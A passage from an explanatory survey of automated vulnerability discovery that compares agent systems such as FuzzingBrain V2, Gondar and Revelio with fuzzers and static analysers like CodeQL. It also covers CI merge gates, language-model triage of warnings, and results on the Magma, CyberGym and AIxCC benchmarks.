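*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to make that choice. It organises the search around "suspicious points", each a short record of one possible bug. The record gives the function, the type of flaw, where the problem lies in the function's logic, and a score for how likely the bug is to be real. It describes the location using landmarks, such as a copy that follows a certain check, because models often get line numbers wrong. The researchers chose this level of detail because models tend to miss bugs when asked about a long function and lack context when asked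 about a single line.

Several agents handle each suspicious point in turn:

1. One agent divides the code that a harness can reach into at most five areas, each covering a feature of the program.
2. Another reads one function at a time and records anything that looks suspicious, even if it is unsure.
3. A third examines each record more closely and rejects it only if it is certain that there is no bug.
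4. A fourth writes inputs intended to trigger the remaining bugs.

A targeted fuzzer runs each of these inputs. If an input doesn't cause a crash, the fuzzer mutates it while the agent works on its next attempt. A second fuzzer runs in the background and explores more widely, starting from inputs a model wrote. Some of those inputs are based on rejected suspicious points, in case the rejection was a mistake.

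Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 40 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a US government contest. It triggered 36 of them (90%). The agents recorded 1,277 suspicious points, of which only 96 passed the closer examination. The system found one of the 36 vulnerabilities through a point that the agent had wrongly rejected. The test was easier than the contest in one respect, because the researchers gave the system the right harness and sanitizer for each vulnerability.

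The researchers then ran FuzzingBrain V2 on current software, with a budget of about $200 per project. It found 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 projects. By the time they submitted the paper, maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The other 15 may be real too, since the system reports only crashes it can reproduce, and maintainers may not have had time to review them because the researchers started this work only in early 2026.

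One of the new bugs was in a library that converts text between encodings. The existing harness called the standard conversion function, which always reserves enough memory. FuzzingBrain V2 chose a variant that writes into memory supplied by the caller. It wrote a new harness that supplied very little memory, and confirmed an overflow within 12 minutes.

Sheng and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the test on the 40 known vulnerabilities:

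| Part removed | Vulnerabilities triggered |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Background fuzzer | 35 |
| Closer examination of suspicious points | 30 |
| Division of the code into features | 29 |
| Tools that show the agents what happens when the program runs | 28 |
| Targeted fuzzer | 19 |

The background fuzzer mostly saved time. In the full system, it was the first to trigger 21 of the 36 vulnerabilities. Without it, the system triggered only one fewer vulnerability but took up to twice as long on average. Removing the targeted fuzzer hurt the results much more, as the system then found none of the 12 vulnerabilities that the researchers had classed as hard. This does not show that random mutation found those bugs, because the targeted fuzzer also runs the agent's own inputs, and the paper does not separate crashes caused by those inputs from crashes that needed further mutation.

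For comparison, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same 40 tasks, along with the right harness and sanitizer and up to two hours of human guidance on each. Claude Code triggered the vulnerability in 26 of them.

### Gondar and the limits of more computing

Team Atlanta's winning entry in AIxCC combined many tools, including two agent systems that pass their results to fuzzers. The team's *MLLA* describes one of these systems, in which agents map the code, select functions that handle untrusted data, judge which suspected vulnerabilities could be real, and write scripts that generate inputs, which a fuzzer then uses as seeds. MLLA helped find at least seven vulnerabilities in the contest. The team had turned off detailed logging to save money, so they can't say exactly how much MLLA contributed.

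*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, Gondar, which searches Java programs and was measured more carefully after the contest. Java prevents most memory errors, so Gondar looks for calls that are dangerous when an attacker controls the data, such as a call that opens a file or runs a system command. The fuzzer Jazzer has sanitizers that check these calls and report harmful data. To trigger a bug, an input must reach one of these calls and then pass it harmful data.

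This distinction helps explain why extra computing did so little for Jazzer on the team's benchmark of 54 vulnerabilities. The small and large runs described in the previous section both triggered only eight. The large run reached 29 of the 54 vulnerable calls, compared with 26 in the small run, but passed nothing harmful to 21 of those 29. For 18 of the 21, the researchers found that the input had to satisfy conditions too complex for mutation to meet, even though Jazzer's sanitizers gave it some guidance.

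The result supports Team Atlanta's claim that more processors won't find more bugs, but it covers only one fuzzer on one benchmark over one day. Jazzer started without sample inputs wherever OSS-Fuzz had none, which is a serious handicap when the program expects input such as a valid archive. Good samples might have helped more than the extra processors did.

Gondar starts with CodeQL, a static analyser, which lists every potentially dangerous call (8,262 across the benchmark). Simple filters and an agent then discard calls that look harmless or unreachable. With OpenAI's GPT-5, this left 383 calls, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones. A second agent reads the code on the way to each remaining call and writes inputs to reach it, using a debugger to see how far each input gets. Jazzer, a fuzzer, searches at the same time. When Jazzer has an input that reaches a dangerous call, whether it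 came from mutation or from the second agent, a third agent tries to turn it into one that triggers the bug. Every attempt, including the failures, goes back to Jazzer for mutation.

It took both an agent and a fuzzer to trigger one vulnerability in Apache ZooKeeper, a program for coordinating servers. The third agent identified the flaw and built archives that were almost right, but none of them triggered it. The fuzzer Jazzer then mutated these archives until one did.

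With GPT-5, Gondar triggered 37 of the 54 vulnerabilities. Without the agent that reaches dangerous calls, it reached 29 of the vulnerable calls instead of 42. Without the third agent, which turns those inputs into working ones, it triggered only 18 vulnerabilities. Seven of the 37 required both Jazzer and the agents, because neither Jazzer alone nor the agents' own inputs triggered them. The model still found most of the vulnerabilities, since the third agent itself wrote working inputs for 30, though it started from inputs that Jazzer had passed to it.

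Fleischer and colleagues also tested a simple agent with no fuzzer. It could read the source and run the harness, and they told it where the vulnerable call was. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it triggered 16 of the 54 vulnerabilities, while Gondar triggered 41 with the same model. The simple agent used about $19 in model fees and Gondar about $2,950, partly because Gondar had to find the vulnerable calls itself. Spending doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gondar triggered 29 with a cheap open-weight model for about $50. But the simple agent also lacked Gondar's specialised agents, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the fuzzer.

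## How do rule checks in continuous integration work, and how do agents differ?

Some rule checks only search for code that looks risky. Others examine the program more deeply by following data through it or calculating which values a variable could hold. These deeper checks are better at telling safe code from unsafe code, but they take longer to run and are harder to build.

### Three kinds of static check

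The simplest checks match patterns in the code. Flawfinder, for example, looks for the names of risky functions. Semgrep, an open-source analyser, uses patterns that resemble the code they match and compares structure rather than text, so spacing and line breaks don't matter. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, turns a program into a database and runs its rules as queries. GitHub's *Detecting a potential buffer overflow* develops one of these rules. Text in C ends with an extra zero byte. The rule looks for code that reserves exactly as many bytes as the text has characters, which leaves no room for the zero byte.

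Data-tracing rules follow untrusted data from a source, such as a file or a web request, to a sink, such as the size of a copy or a command that the program runs. The source and the sink can be in different functions or files. CodeQL and Semgrep both support these rules.

Other checks calculate which values a variable may take. Infer, an analyser from Meta, has a checker that estimates the range of an array index and compares it with the size of the array. Eva, part of the Frama-C platform for analysing C programs, calculates a set of possible values for each variable at each point in the program. The set is meant to include every value that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

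### Tracing the length in `read_name`

The function `read_name`, from the first section, reads a length from a file and copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. A data-tracing rule for this flaw needs a source (the contents of the file), a sink (the number of bytes that `memcpy` copies) and a barrier, which is any check that makes the data safe before it reaches the sink. In this rule, the barrier is a comparison that limits the length.

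The analyser starts where the program reads the file and follows the data into `record`. The first byte of `record` goes into `length`, which goes into `memcpy`. The analyser finds no comparison along this path, so it issues a warning that lists each step.

Suppose the developer adds a line that rejects any length above 64. The path now has a barrier, so the warning disappears. But if the developer types 640 by mistake, a rule that accepts any comparison as a barrier also gives no warning, although the bug remains. A value analysis would catch the mistake. One byte can hold anything from 0 to 255, and a limit of 640 excludes none of those values, so the copy can still exceed 64 bytes.

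A tool warns about `read_name` only if someone has written a rule that covers it. Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, found that CodeQL's standard rules for this type of flaw detect an array index that is too large, but not a `memcpy` that may copy more data than its destination can hold. They filled the gap with a pattern rule that flags memory copies unless the code limits their length in one of two familiar ways. In binutils, a collection of programming tools with 1.84 million lines of code, the rule flagged 619 places. One was a real overflow, but the rule could not show whether the length there ever exceeded the available memory.

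### Why every analyser makes mistakes

Any program analyser must miss some flaws, flag some safe code, or sometimes fail to give an answer. Suppose a program performs a long calculation and then overruns a buffer. The overrun happens only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect analyser would have to work out whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

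Designers can choose which of these mistakes to accept. A sound analyser, such as Eva, accounts for everything the program could do, so if it rules out an overrun, that overrun cannot happen in the code it analysed. However, it raises false alarms because it reports any overrun it cannot rule out. A more precise analysis raises fewer false alarms but takes more computing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that an analysis precise enough to dismiss the false alarms may take too much computing to run on the whole Linux kernel.

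*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a false warning caused by imprecise tracking. A small Java program stores a user's text in a lookup table under one key and a harmless fixed text under another. It then retrieves the harmless text and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn that the user could control the command, because they record that untrusted data went into the table and that something came out, but not which key the program used.

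The example comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. CodeQL flagged 97% of the flawed programs, but also 68% of the harmless ones. Joern, an analyser with only a few default rules for Java, flagged 8% of the flawed programs and 7% of the harmless ones.

CodeQL also lets users choose between more warnings and fewer false alarms. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for C and C++*, a standard set of rules runs by default, and an extended set adds slightly less precise rules, meaning that more of their warnings are false. The default set includes the rule in GitHub's *Likely overrunning write*, which analyses the bounds of the values involved. Only the extended sets include the less certain version in GitHub's *Potentially overrunning write* and the data-tracing rule in GitHub's *Unbounded write*, which looks for copies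 with no upper limit on their size.

### What happens when a developer proposes a change

Teams want the results of rule checks within minutes, while the developer still has the change in mind. They can also require a change to pass a check before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. If the check fails, the developer must fix the code or persuade someone that the warning is wrong.

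An established program may have many warnings before anyone turns on this gate. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on 79 versions of real Java projects and got 3,426 warnings, an average of 43 each. If every warning blocked a merge, work would stop, so teams record the existing warnings as a baseline and block only changes that add new ones. This works because rule checks are repeatable. If the rules and the tool's version stay the same, a new warning must come from the change.

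Developers can also mark individual warnings to be ignored. Xiong and Zhang cite research that found 50.8% of these marks no longer silenced any warning, though they could hide a real warning later.

### Rule checks and agents compared

| | Rule check in CI | Agent that runs code |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | All the code its rules cover, often reporting only what a change adds | The parts it chooses to read, and the program's behaviour on the inputs it tries |
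| Evidence | A line number and the name of a rule, sometimes with the path the data takes | A reproducer and a sanitizer report if it succeeds; otherwise a written argument |
| Repeatability | Same result on the same code with the same version | Can differ between runs |
| Time | Usually minutes, but longer for deep value analysis | Minutes to hours, up to a limit that someone sets |
| Cost | A little computing, plus people's time to deal with false alarms | Model fees for every run, often several dollars, plus people's time to check reports |
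| Source of knowledge | People who write the rules and list sources and sinks | The model's training, its instructions, and what it reads in the project |
| Bugs in view | Those that match a rule | Any that the model can recognise, though crashes are the easiest to confirm |

A clean result from a rule check is narrow but definite, because it means the analyser found nothing that matches its rules, whereas a clean result from an agent means only that one search found nothing.

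Rule checks and agents can also work in sequence. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues' system, SAILOR, uses CodeQL rules to decide where to look. In binutils, the rules produced 19,140 findings, which simple filters cut to 1,260. For each of these, a language model writes code that sets up the suspicious function for KLEE, a tool that treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would cause a failure. SAILOR then runs the program's own code on those values with AddressSanitizer enabled.

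On ten C and C++ projects, SAILOR found 379 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, while Claude Code, an agent with access to all the code, found 12. Without the static analysis, SAILOR's total fell by a factor of about 12. The rules were useful as a guide, although most of their findings did not lead to bugs. Some of the crashes may require data that no real input would produce, because SAILOR can call internal functions directly with data it has constructed.

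### Dullien's argument about randomness

In his September 2026 talk *An age of experimentation*, Thomas Dullien, a mathematician and security researcher at OpenAI, argues that people discovered reasoning models more than they constructed them, much as people discovered fire, and so have to learn about them by experiment. He says the models can do things that seemed impossible four or five years earlier, such as explaining what a piece of code is for. But adding a model to a software workflow also adds randomness.

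Software engineers rely on computers being deterministic, which means doing the same thing each time. Dullien gives the example of continuous integration, where a team retests software to see whether it still behaves as before. Repeatable results let the team try a change, see its effect and quickly move on to the next one.

Dullien calls determinism "a fragile construct" that generations of electrical engineers worked to maintain, and sees it breaking down in three stages. The first was Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip to change bits in neighbouring rows. The second was Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let attackers infer secrets from small timing differences. The third is language models, because the meaning of a program's output may now vary too. Each stage affected security, and Dullien considers it unclear how much determinism will remain.

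If an agent that checks code before it is merged rejects a change and later accepts the identical change, the developer can't tell whether the code has a problem. A careless developer could resubmit the change until the agent accepts it.

Some of this randomness is an engineering choice. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, attributes it to deliberate random sampling of words, unannounced model updates, numerical rounding, and the routing of requests to different parts of a model. Users can sometimes turn off the sampling, but the other causes remain. Research by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), found that results vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load. The laboratory rewrote the relevant calculations so that a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, ran deterministically.

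Repeatability alone would not make a model equivalent to a rule check. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by a security company, compares language models with compilers and stresses that compilers also give guarantees about meaning. A fully repeatable model might still change its verdict after a developer renamed a variable or added a comment, whereas a data-tracing rule should not, because the data still takes the same path.

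sklar.rocks' *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), a programmer's blog post, takes the opposite view: the result has to be exact, but the way of reaching it does not. This fits bug-finding quite well. An agent may need ten different attempts to find an overflow in `read_name`, but once it has saved a suitable file, anyone can run the program on that file and get the same failure. Dullien's concern applies more strongly when the model's opinion is itself the result.

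### Should fixed rules remain the gate?

A team can use both tools by making fixed rules the condition for merging and running agents separately. Developers then get a quick, repeatable result on each change and can look up the rule if they disagree. The agents can run for hours without delaying merges.

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide for developers (OpenSSF, 2026) supports much of this arrangement. The foundation warns that a single AI run will probably miss flaws that later runs would find, and recommends repeating the search with several approaches until it stops finding anything useful. That is hard to do while a developer waits to merge. The foundation also recommends turning each fixed vulnerability into a test, a static rule or a fuzz harness, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. A bug found by an agent can therefore lead to a new check in the merge gate, even if the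 agent itself doesn't run there.

Letting a model decide can also make results inconsistent. *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), QCon San Francisco's summary of a talk by Dianhuan Lin of the monitoring company Datadog, describes models that classify the same activity as malicious on one run and harmless on the next. This tends to happen when the evidence is incomplete and human experts might disagree, so a gate based on a model's judgement would be least consistent in these cases.

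The main argument against this arrangement is that fixed rules miss flaws their writers did not foresee. The unchecked `memcpy` is an ordinary mistake, yet CodeQL's standard rules did not cover it. If an agent reviews code only after the merge, such a flaw is already in the main version. The delay may do little harm for a browser that an agent reviews daily and users receive later, but it matters more for a website that deploys each change immediately.

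False alarms weaken the gate too. If it keeps stopping good code, developers lose trust in it and start silencing warnings without reading them.

These objections are a reason to let agents block some changes but not approve any. If an agent produces a reproducer for a new flaw, a CI server can run it and stop the merge on evidence anyone can check. If the agent finds nothing, the change must still pass the other checks. The team would still have to pay for a search on every change and decide how long to wait for it.

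### Language models that sort warnings

Developers can also use a language model to filter out false alarms from the rule checks before people read the warnings. If the model wrongly dismisses a warning, it hides a bug that a tool had already found. Li and colleagues point out that dismissing a warning is also logically harder than confirming a bug. One failing run proves that a bug exists, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every run that could fail.

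Xiong and Zhang tested three scaffolds (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with three models on the OWASP Benchmark. At least one of four static analysers had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best combination, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that share to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 22% of the programs with real flaws (314 of the 1,411 on which it completed a run).

The agent's error rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. It wrongly dismissed about 1% of SQL injections, where untrusted text changes a database query, and 2% of command injections. It also dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, often treating them as poor practice rather than vulnerabilities. The agent could trace the data through the code in the injection cases, but judging encryption requires knowing which methods are weak and when that matters.

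These agents mostly read code rather than running it. The researchers examined 256 cases where SWE-agent correctly dismissed a warning that the same model, given a single prompt, had accepted. The agent often opened other files, and sometimes used Python to calculate whether a condition could ever be true. It tried to compile and run a small Java test in only four cases, and those attempts failed because the compiler was missing. The study therefore doesn't show how well an agent sorts warnings when it can test them.

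Results on real Java projects show the same tradeoff between dismissing false alarms and keeping real problems. Xiong and Zhang judged 31 of 50 CodeQL warnings to be false and 19 to be real. OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly dismissed 93% of the false alarms it assessed, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of 18 real problems. With DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands dismissed no real problems but only 12 of the 31 false alarms.

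SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 CodeQL warnings from recent C and C++ code. It dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 real problems. The same model dismissed eight false alarms when given a single prompt, and adding all the files that the agent had opened did not raise that number. Searching step by step therefore seems to have helped the agent. However, some of the warnings were about things like unused variables, which are easier to check than whether an attacker can overrun a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

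Li and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared two systems that let the model decide, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and an earlier research system called BugLens, with their own system, EVIDENT, which leaves the decision to Eva. The last column below, worked out from the published counts, gives the true positive rate among the warnings that remained:

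| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded | Warnings left | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 44% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 44% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 41% |

These methods had similar true positive rates, all roughly double the original 20%, but they differed in how many real bugs they discarded. Codex discarded 45% of them, and 28% when warned to be careful. EVIDENT discarded none, but it left more false alarms for people to read.

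In EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that sets up the suspicious driver code so that Eva can analyse it without the rest of the kernel. EVIDENT removes a warning only if Eva shows that the error can't occur in this program. The model might accidentally exclude the inputs that trigger the bug, so EVIDENT requires numerical inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious line without skipping earlier steps in the reported data path.

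One example is a bug in a sound driver that an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had all missed. The code rejects any count above 16 before using it to fill a 16-entry array. But the count is a 64-bit number that may be negative, and the program shortens it to 32 bits after the check, so some negative numbers pass and then become positive numbers above 16. Eva catches the bug because it follows the full range of values through both the check and the shortening.

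Li and colleagues also tested giving the model more control. When it could choose the input values and nothing checked its setup, the system discarded nine real bugs. When Eva did the analysis but GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the system discarded four real bugs, three of them because the model reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers. This second setup also removed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did alone.

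EVIDENT's perfect score is based on only 40 bugs, 39 of them from two groups of drivers, so it could discard a few percent of real bugs elsewhere. Its checks do not prove that the small program preserves every way to trigger the error. With GPT-5.5, it cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes per warning, mostly for Eva's analysis, though it can process warnings in parallel. That is slow for a gate with hundreds of warnings to check, but manageable for a change that adds one or two.

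## What share of known vulnerabilities does each approach find?

Hassler and colleagues ran 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on the 112 known bugs in Magma to measure their detection rates. They did not test agents, which other researchers have tested on different bugs and under different conditions.

### Fuzzers and static analysers on the same bugs

Each fuzzer ran ten times on each program, for 48 hours each time. Magma includes a small check beside each bug to record when an input meets the conditions for triggering it, so the fuzzers got credit even where an ordinary sanitizer might not have stopped the program. Hassler and colleagues counted a bug as found if a fuzzer triggered it in at least one of the ten runs.

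The researchers counted a bug as found if a static analyser reported the expected type of flaw, or a similar type, in the function that contained the bug. This was generous, because they accepted up to 27 related types for each expected one. By this measure, the best static analyser, CodeQL, found 31 bugs (28%), compared with 37 (33%) for the best fuzzer, AFL++.

When the researchers read the warnings themselves, CodeQL's total fell from 31 to eight. The table uses these confirmed finds for the static analysers:

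| Tool | Bugs found, of 112 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 fuzzers together | 43 | 38% |
| AFL++ | 37 | 33% |
| All five static analysers together | 12 | 11% |
| CodeQL | 8 | 7% |
| Flawfinder | 5 | 4% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 3 | 3% |
| Infer | 2 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 2 | 2% |

The study's best-known result is that fuzzers and static analysers found nearly separate sets of bugs. Under the automatic matching, fuzzers alone found 33 of the 112 bugs, static analysers alone found 30, both found ten, and neither found 39. Two groups that each find a bit more than a third of the bugs would share only about 15 if their finds were unrelated, so an overlap of ten is only modestly lower than chance. The figure of 30 also depends on the lenient matching. If only the 12 confirmed static finds are counted, the two groups found at most 55 bugs, so the 18 tools together missed more than half.

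Fuzzers and static analysers missed bugs for different reasons. In OpenSSL, PHP and the XML library libxml2, the fuzzers never reached the code that contained many of the bugs. In Poppler, SQLite and the image library libpng, they often reached the right code but did not meet the conditions for the failure. One PHP bug occurs only on 32-bit machines, where a number overflows, and no fuzzer could trigger it because the researchers had built everything for 64-bit machines. A static analyser can in principle consider both types of machine. The static analysers did badly on temporal memory errors and other misuse of resources, probably because these often involve several functions and the analysers mostly reasoned about one function at a time.

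Hassler and colleagues switched on every security-related check and got about 44,000 warnings, far more than any team could use to block changes. A typical CI setup would enable fewer rules, so it would probably find no more of these bugs than the table shows unless the team wrote its own rules.

### CyberGym

AI companies often report how well their models do on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws all of them from the records of OSS-Fuzz. In the standard test, Level 1, the agent receives the source code from just before the fix, a copy of the program built with a sanitizer, and a description of the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions, typically about 24 words long, from the notes that developers had attached to their fixes.

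The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit attempts, see what the program does and try again. Wang and colleagues judge the result by running the input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The sanitizer must report an error in the old version and none in the new one, so that an agent doesn't get credit for some other crash.

If an input crashes both the vulnerable and the fixed version, it may have triggered another bug, or the fix may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions of the programs, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

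When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, 17.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 cases. The agents did best when a very short input was enough. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 55% of the cases where the input saved by OSS-Fuzz was shorter than ten bytes, but on only 10–15% of those where it was longer than 100 bytes, which made up about two-thirds of all cases.

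Scores then rose quickly. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that collects published results, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. A wiki page, *CyberGym Benchmark*, gives 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 88.45% in May 2026 for MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90%.

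Small differences between the top scores mean little. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures come from the test itself, such as descriptions that do not match the fix. It thinks the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a similar problem with the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. Scores on many of them were close to the maximum, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits.

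### Reproducing a bug is not discovering it

The CyberGym percentages measure how often an agent can reproduce a known flaw when told what is wrong and roughly where, so they are not detection rates in the sense used for Magma. Reproducing flaws is useful because public reports often describe a vulnerability without including an input that triggers it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce one vulnerability.

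They also measured how much the description helps. With GPT-4.1 and a general coding agent called OpenHands, they varied the information that the agent received:

| What the agent received | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Source code only (Level 0) | 3.5% |
| Code and description (Level 1) | 9.4% |
| Also the place where the program crashed (Level 2) | 13.1% |
| Also the developers' fix (Level 3) | 17.1% |

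The description nearly tripled the agent's success rate. This ratio can't be applied to current models, which may need the description less. The 3.5% success rate without a description understates what the agent could discover, because it might well have found a different bug, which earned no credit. When agents searched the latest versions of 431 projects without descriptions, GPT-4.1 found 7 new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22.

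CyberGym cannot show whether agents find more vulnerabilities than fuzzers, because fuzzers found every bug in the set and would score 100% given enough time. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to find vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. The same group has since published CyberGym-E2E, whose 920 tasks, drawn from 139 projects, cover finding, triggering and fixing flaws.

### The AIxCC final

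In AIxCC, the contest that Team Atlanta won, the systems had to find bugs without being given descriptions of them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the final in 2025. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java programs in which the organisers had planted bugs.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%). In the semifinal a year earlier, with different bugs and rules, the rate was 37%. The systems in the final also fixed 43 of the planted bugs and found 18 real ones, six in C and 12 in Java.

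The 86% is for all seven systems combined. Zhang, Park and colleagues, some of whom belonged to competing teams, analysed the final in a 2026 paper. They found that two of the top three systems stopped working partway through, and that a fault kept the winning system from working on any task from Apache POI, a Java library. The scoring also rewarded more than search, because a fix earned three times as many points as an input that demonstrated a bug.

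Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real bugs, while DARPA counted 18. Neither total gives a detection rate because nobody knows how many real bugs the programs contained.

DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful task, whether a team demonstrated a bug, fixed one, assessed a static-analysis report, or linked related results. Several teams could also succeed with the same bug. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models. That is roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct bugs (54 planted and 18 real), although the money also paid for fixes and duplicated work.

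### How many of the planted bugs could a fuzzer find?

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same 63 bugs. They gave it the right harness for each bug, 16 processor cores and up to six hours, and counted a bug as found if any of three runs triggered it.

| Language | Planted bugs | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by the AI systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
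| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer's detection rate was 54% overall, but 75% for C and only 17% for Java. Many of the Java bugs needed structured input, such as a valid XML document, and others made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers have difficulty handling. The organisers had also deliberately made some of the C bugs easy to trigger so that those tasks would test fixing bugs and recognising duplicates.

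The 22 extra bugs are good evidence that language models helped. Nearly all the systems contained a fuzzer much like the one in this test. One team, Fuzzing Brain, used almost nothing except such a fuzzer and language models, yet found several bugs that the fuzzer in this test had missed. Some of the 22 lay behind steps such as compression or URL encoding, which mutation rarely gets past but a model can work out from the code. However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the organisers gave the systems a recent code change to examine, which narrowed the search considerably.

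If DARPA's total of 54 covers the same finds, the seven systems together missed two of the bugs that the fuzzer triggered. Individual systems missed many more, mostly for practical reasons. One bug appeared only on the second run of an input, so systems that checked each input once rejected correct answers. Another, an integer overflow in a video decoder, needed a sanitizer other than the usual AddressSanitizer, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it. The fuzzer's task was easier because the researchers had already chosen the harness and settings.

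FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 C bugs in this set (the result reported earlier), and it had similar help with harnesses and sanitizers.

### Revelio

*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 of the CyberGym vulnerabilities. It told each agent which file contained the flaw but withheld the description of the flaw. This is harder than the standard CyberGym test but easier than searching a whole project. Because the agents had to discover the flaw, the results are detection rates, but only for searches that start in the right file.

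Revelio splits the work between two models. A cheap one, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the code several times from different angles and lists possible bugs. Revelio then removes duplicates and ranks the rest. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tries up to five times to trigger each of the five most promising bugs. Revelio reruns each input that appears to trigger a bug separately, and reports the bug only if a sanitizer stops the program again.

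The researchers compared Revelio with three general coding agents. They told these agents to follow the same two stages, but no software enforced them. An agent's report counted as real only if its input passed the same kind of rerun:

| System | Detection rate on the 100 known bugs | All real bugs found | True positive rate | Total model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 69% | 175 | 100% | $1,590 |
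| Claude Code (mainly Claude Opus 4.7) | 53% | 55 | 51% | $890 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39% | 39 | 40% | $350 |
| Sorcar (Claude Opus 4.7) | 31% | 31 | 72% | $190 |

Revelio's true positive rate results from its reporting rule. The fees in the last column are calculated from the published cost per bug. Hou and colleagues describe that cost as similar across the systems, but Revelio spent nearly twice as much in total as Claude Code and about eight times as much as Sorcar. Part of its lead could therefore come from searching for longer. Some of Claude Code's results came from the older Opus 4.6, because of refusals by the newer model and restrictions on its use.

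A smaller experiment suggests that the scaffold matters as well as the amount spent. Hou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three prompts of increasing detail, and it found 60% of the known bugs with each. With the full Revelio scaffold, the same model found 80%. Total fees were $118 with the scaffold, compared with $100 to $116 for each prompt. But the published counts imply that the test included at most ten known bugs, so the scaffold found only one or two more.

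Revelio found 69% of the known vulnerabilities in its 100 test cases, while AFL++ found 33% of those in Magma. Hou and colleagues compare these figures but note that the comparison isn't direct, because the bugs and budgets differed. A bigger problem is that fuzzers had already found all of Revelio's targets. Hou and colleagues ran neither a fuzzer nor a static analyser on the 100 cases.

The researchers also ran Revelio on seven complete projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. It found 19 new memory-safety bugs for about $300. This count doesn't show how many bugs Revelio missed, but it does show that Revelio can find bugs where fuzzing has already removed many of the easy ones.

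### Agents and CodeQL on the same code

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) compared agents directly with fuzzers and static analysers. They trained a small language model to detect vulnerabilities and built it into an agent that checks a project function by function, looking up others when it needs to. They tested it on five projects that DARPA had modified for AIxCC: the web server Nginx, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the photo-data library libexif, and two Java programs, Tika and ZooKeeper.

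The agents found the most planted bugs, whether they used the new model or either of two larger commercial models. The fuzzers found far fewer. CodeQL, with its default and extended security rules, found two, both in Tika. RepoAudit, which combines static analysis with a language model, found one, in Nginx.

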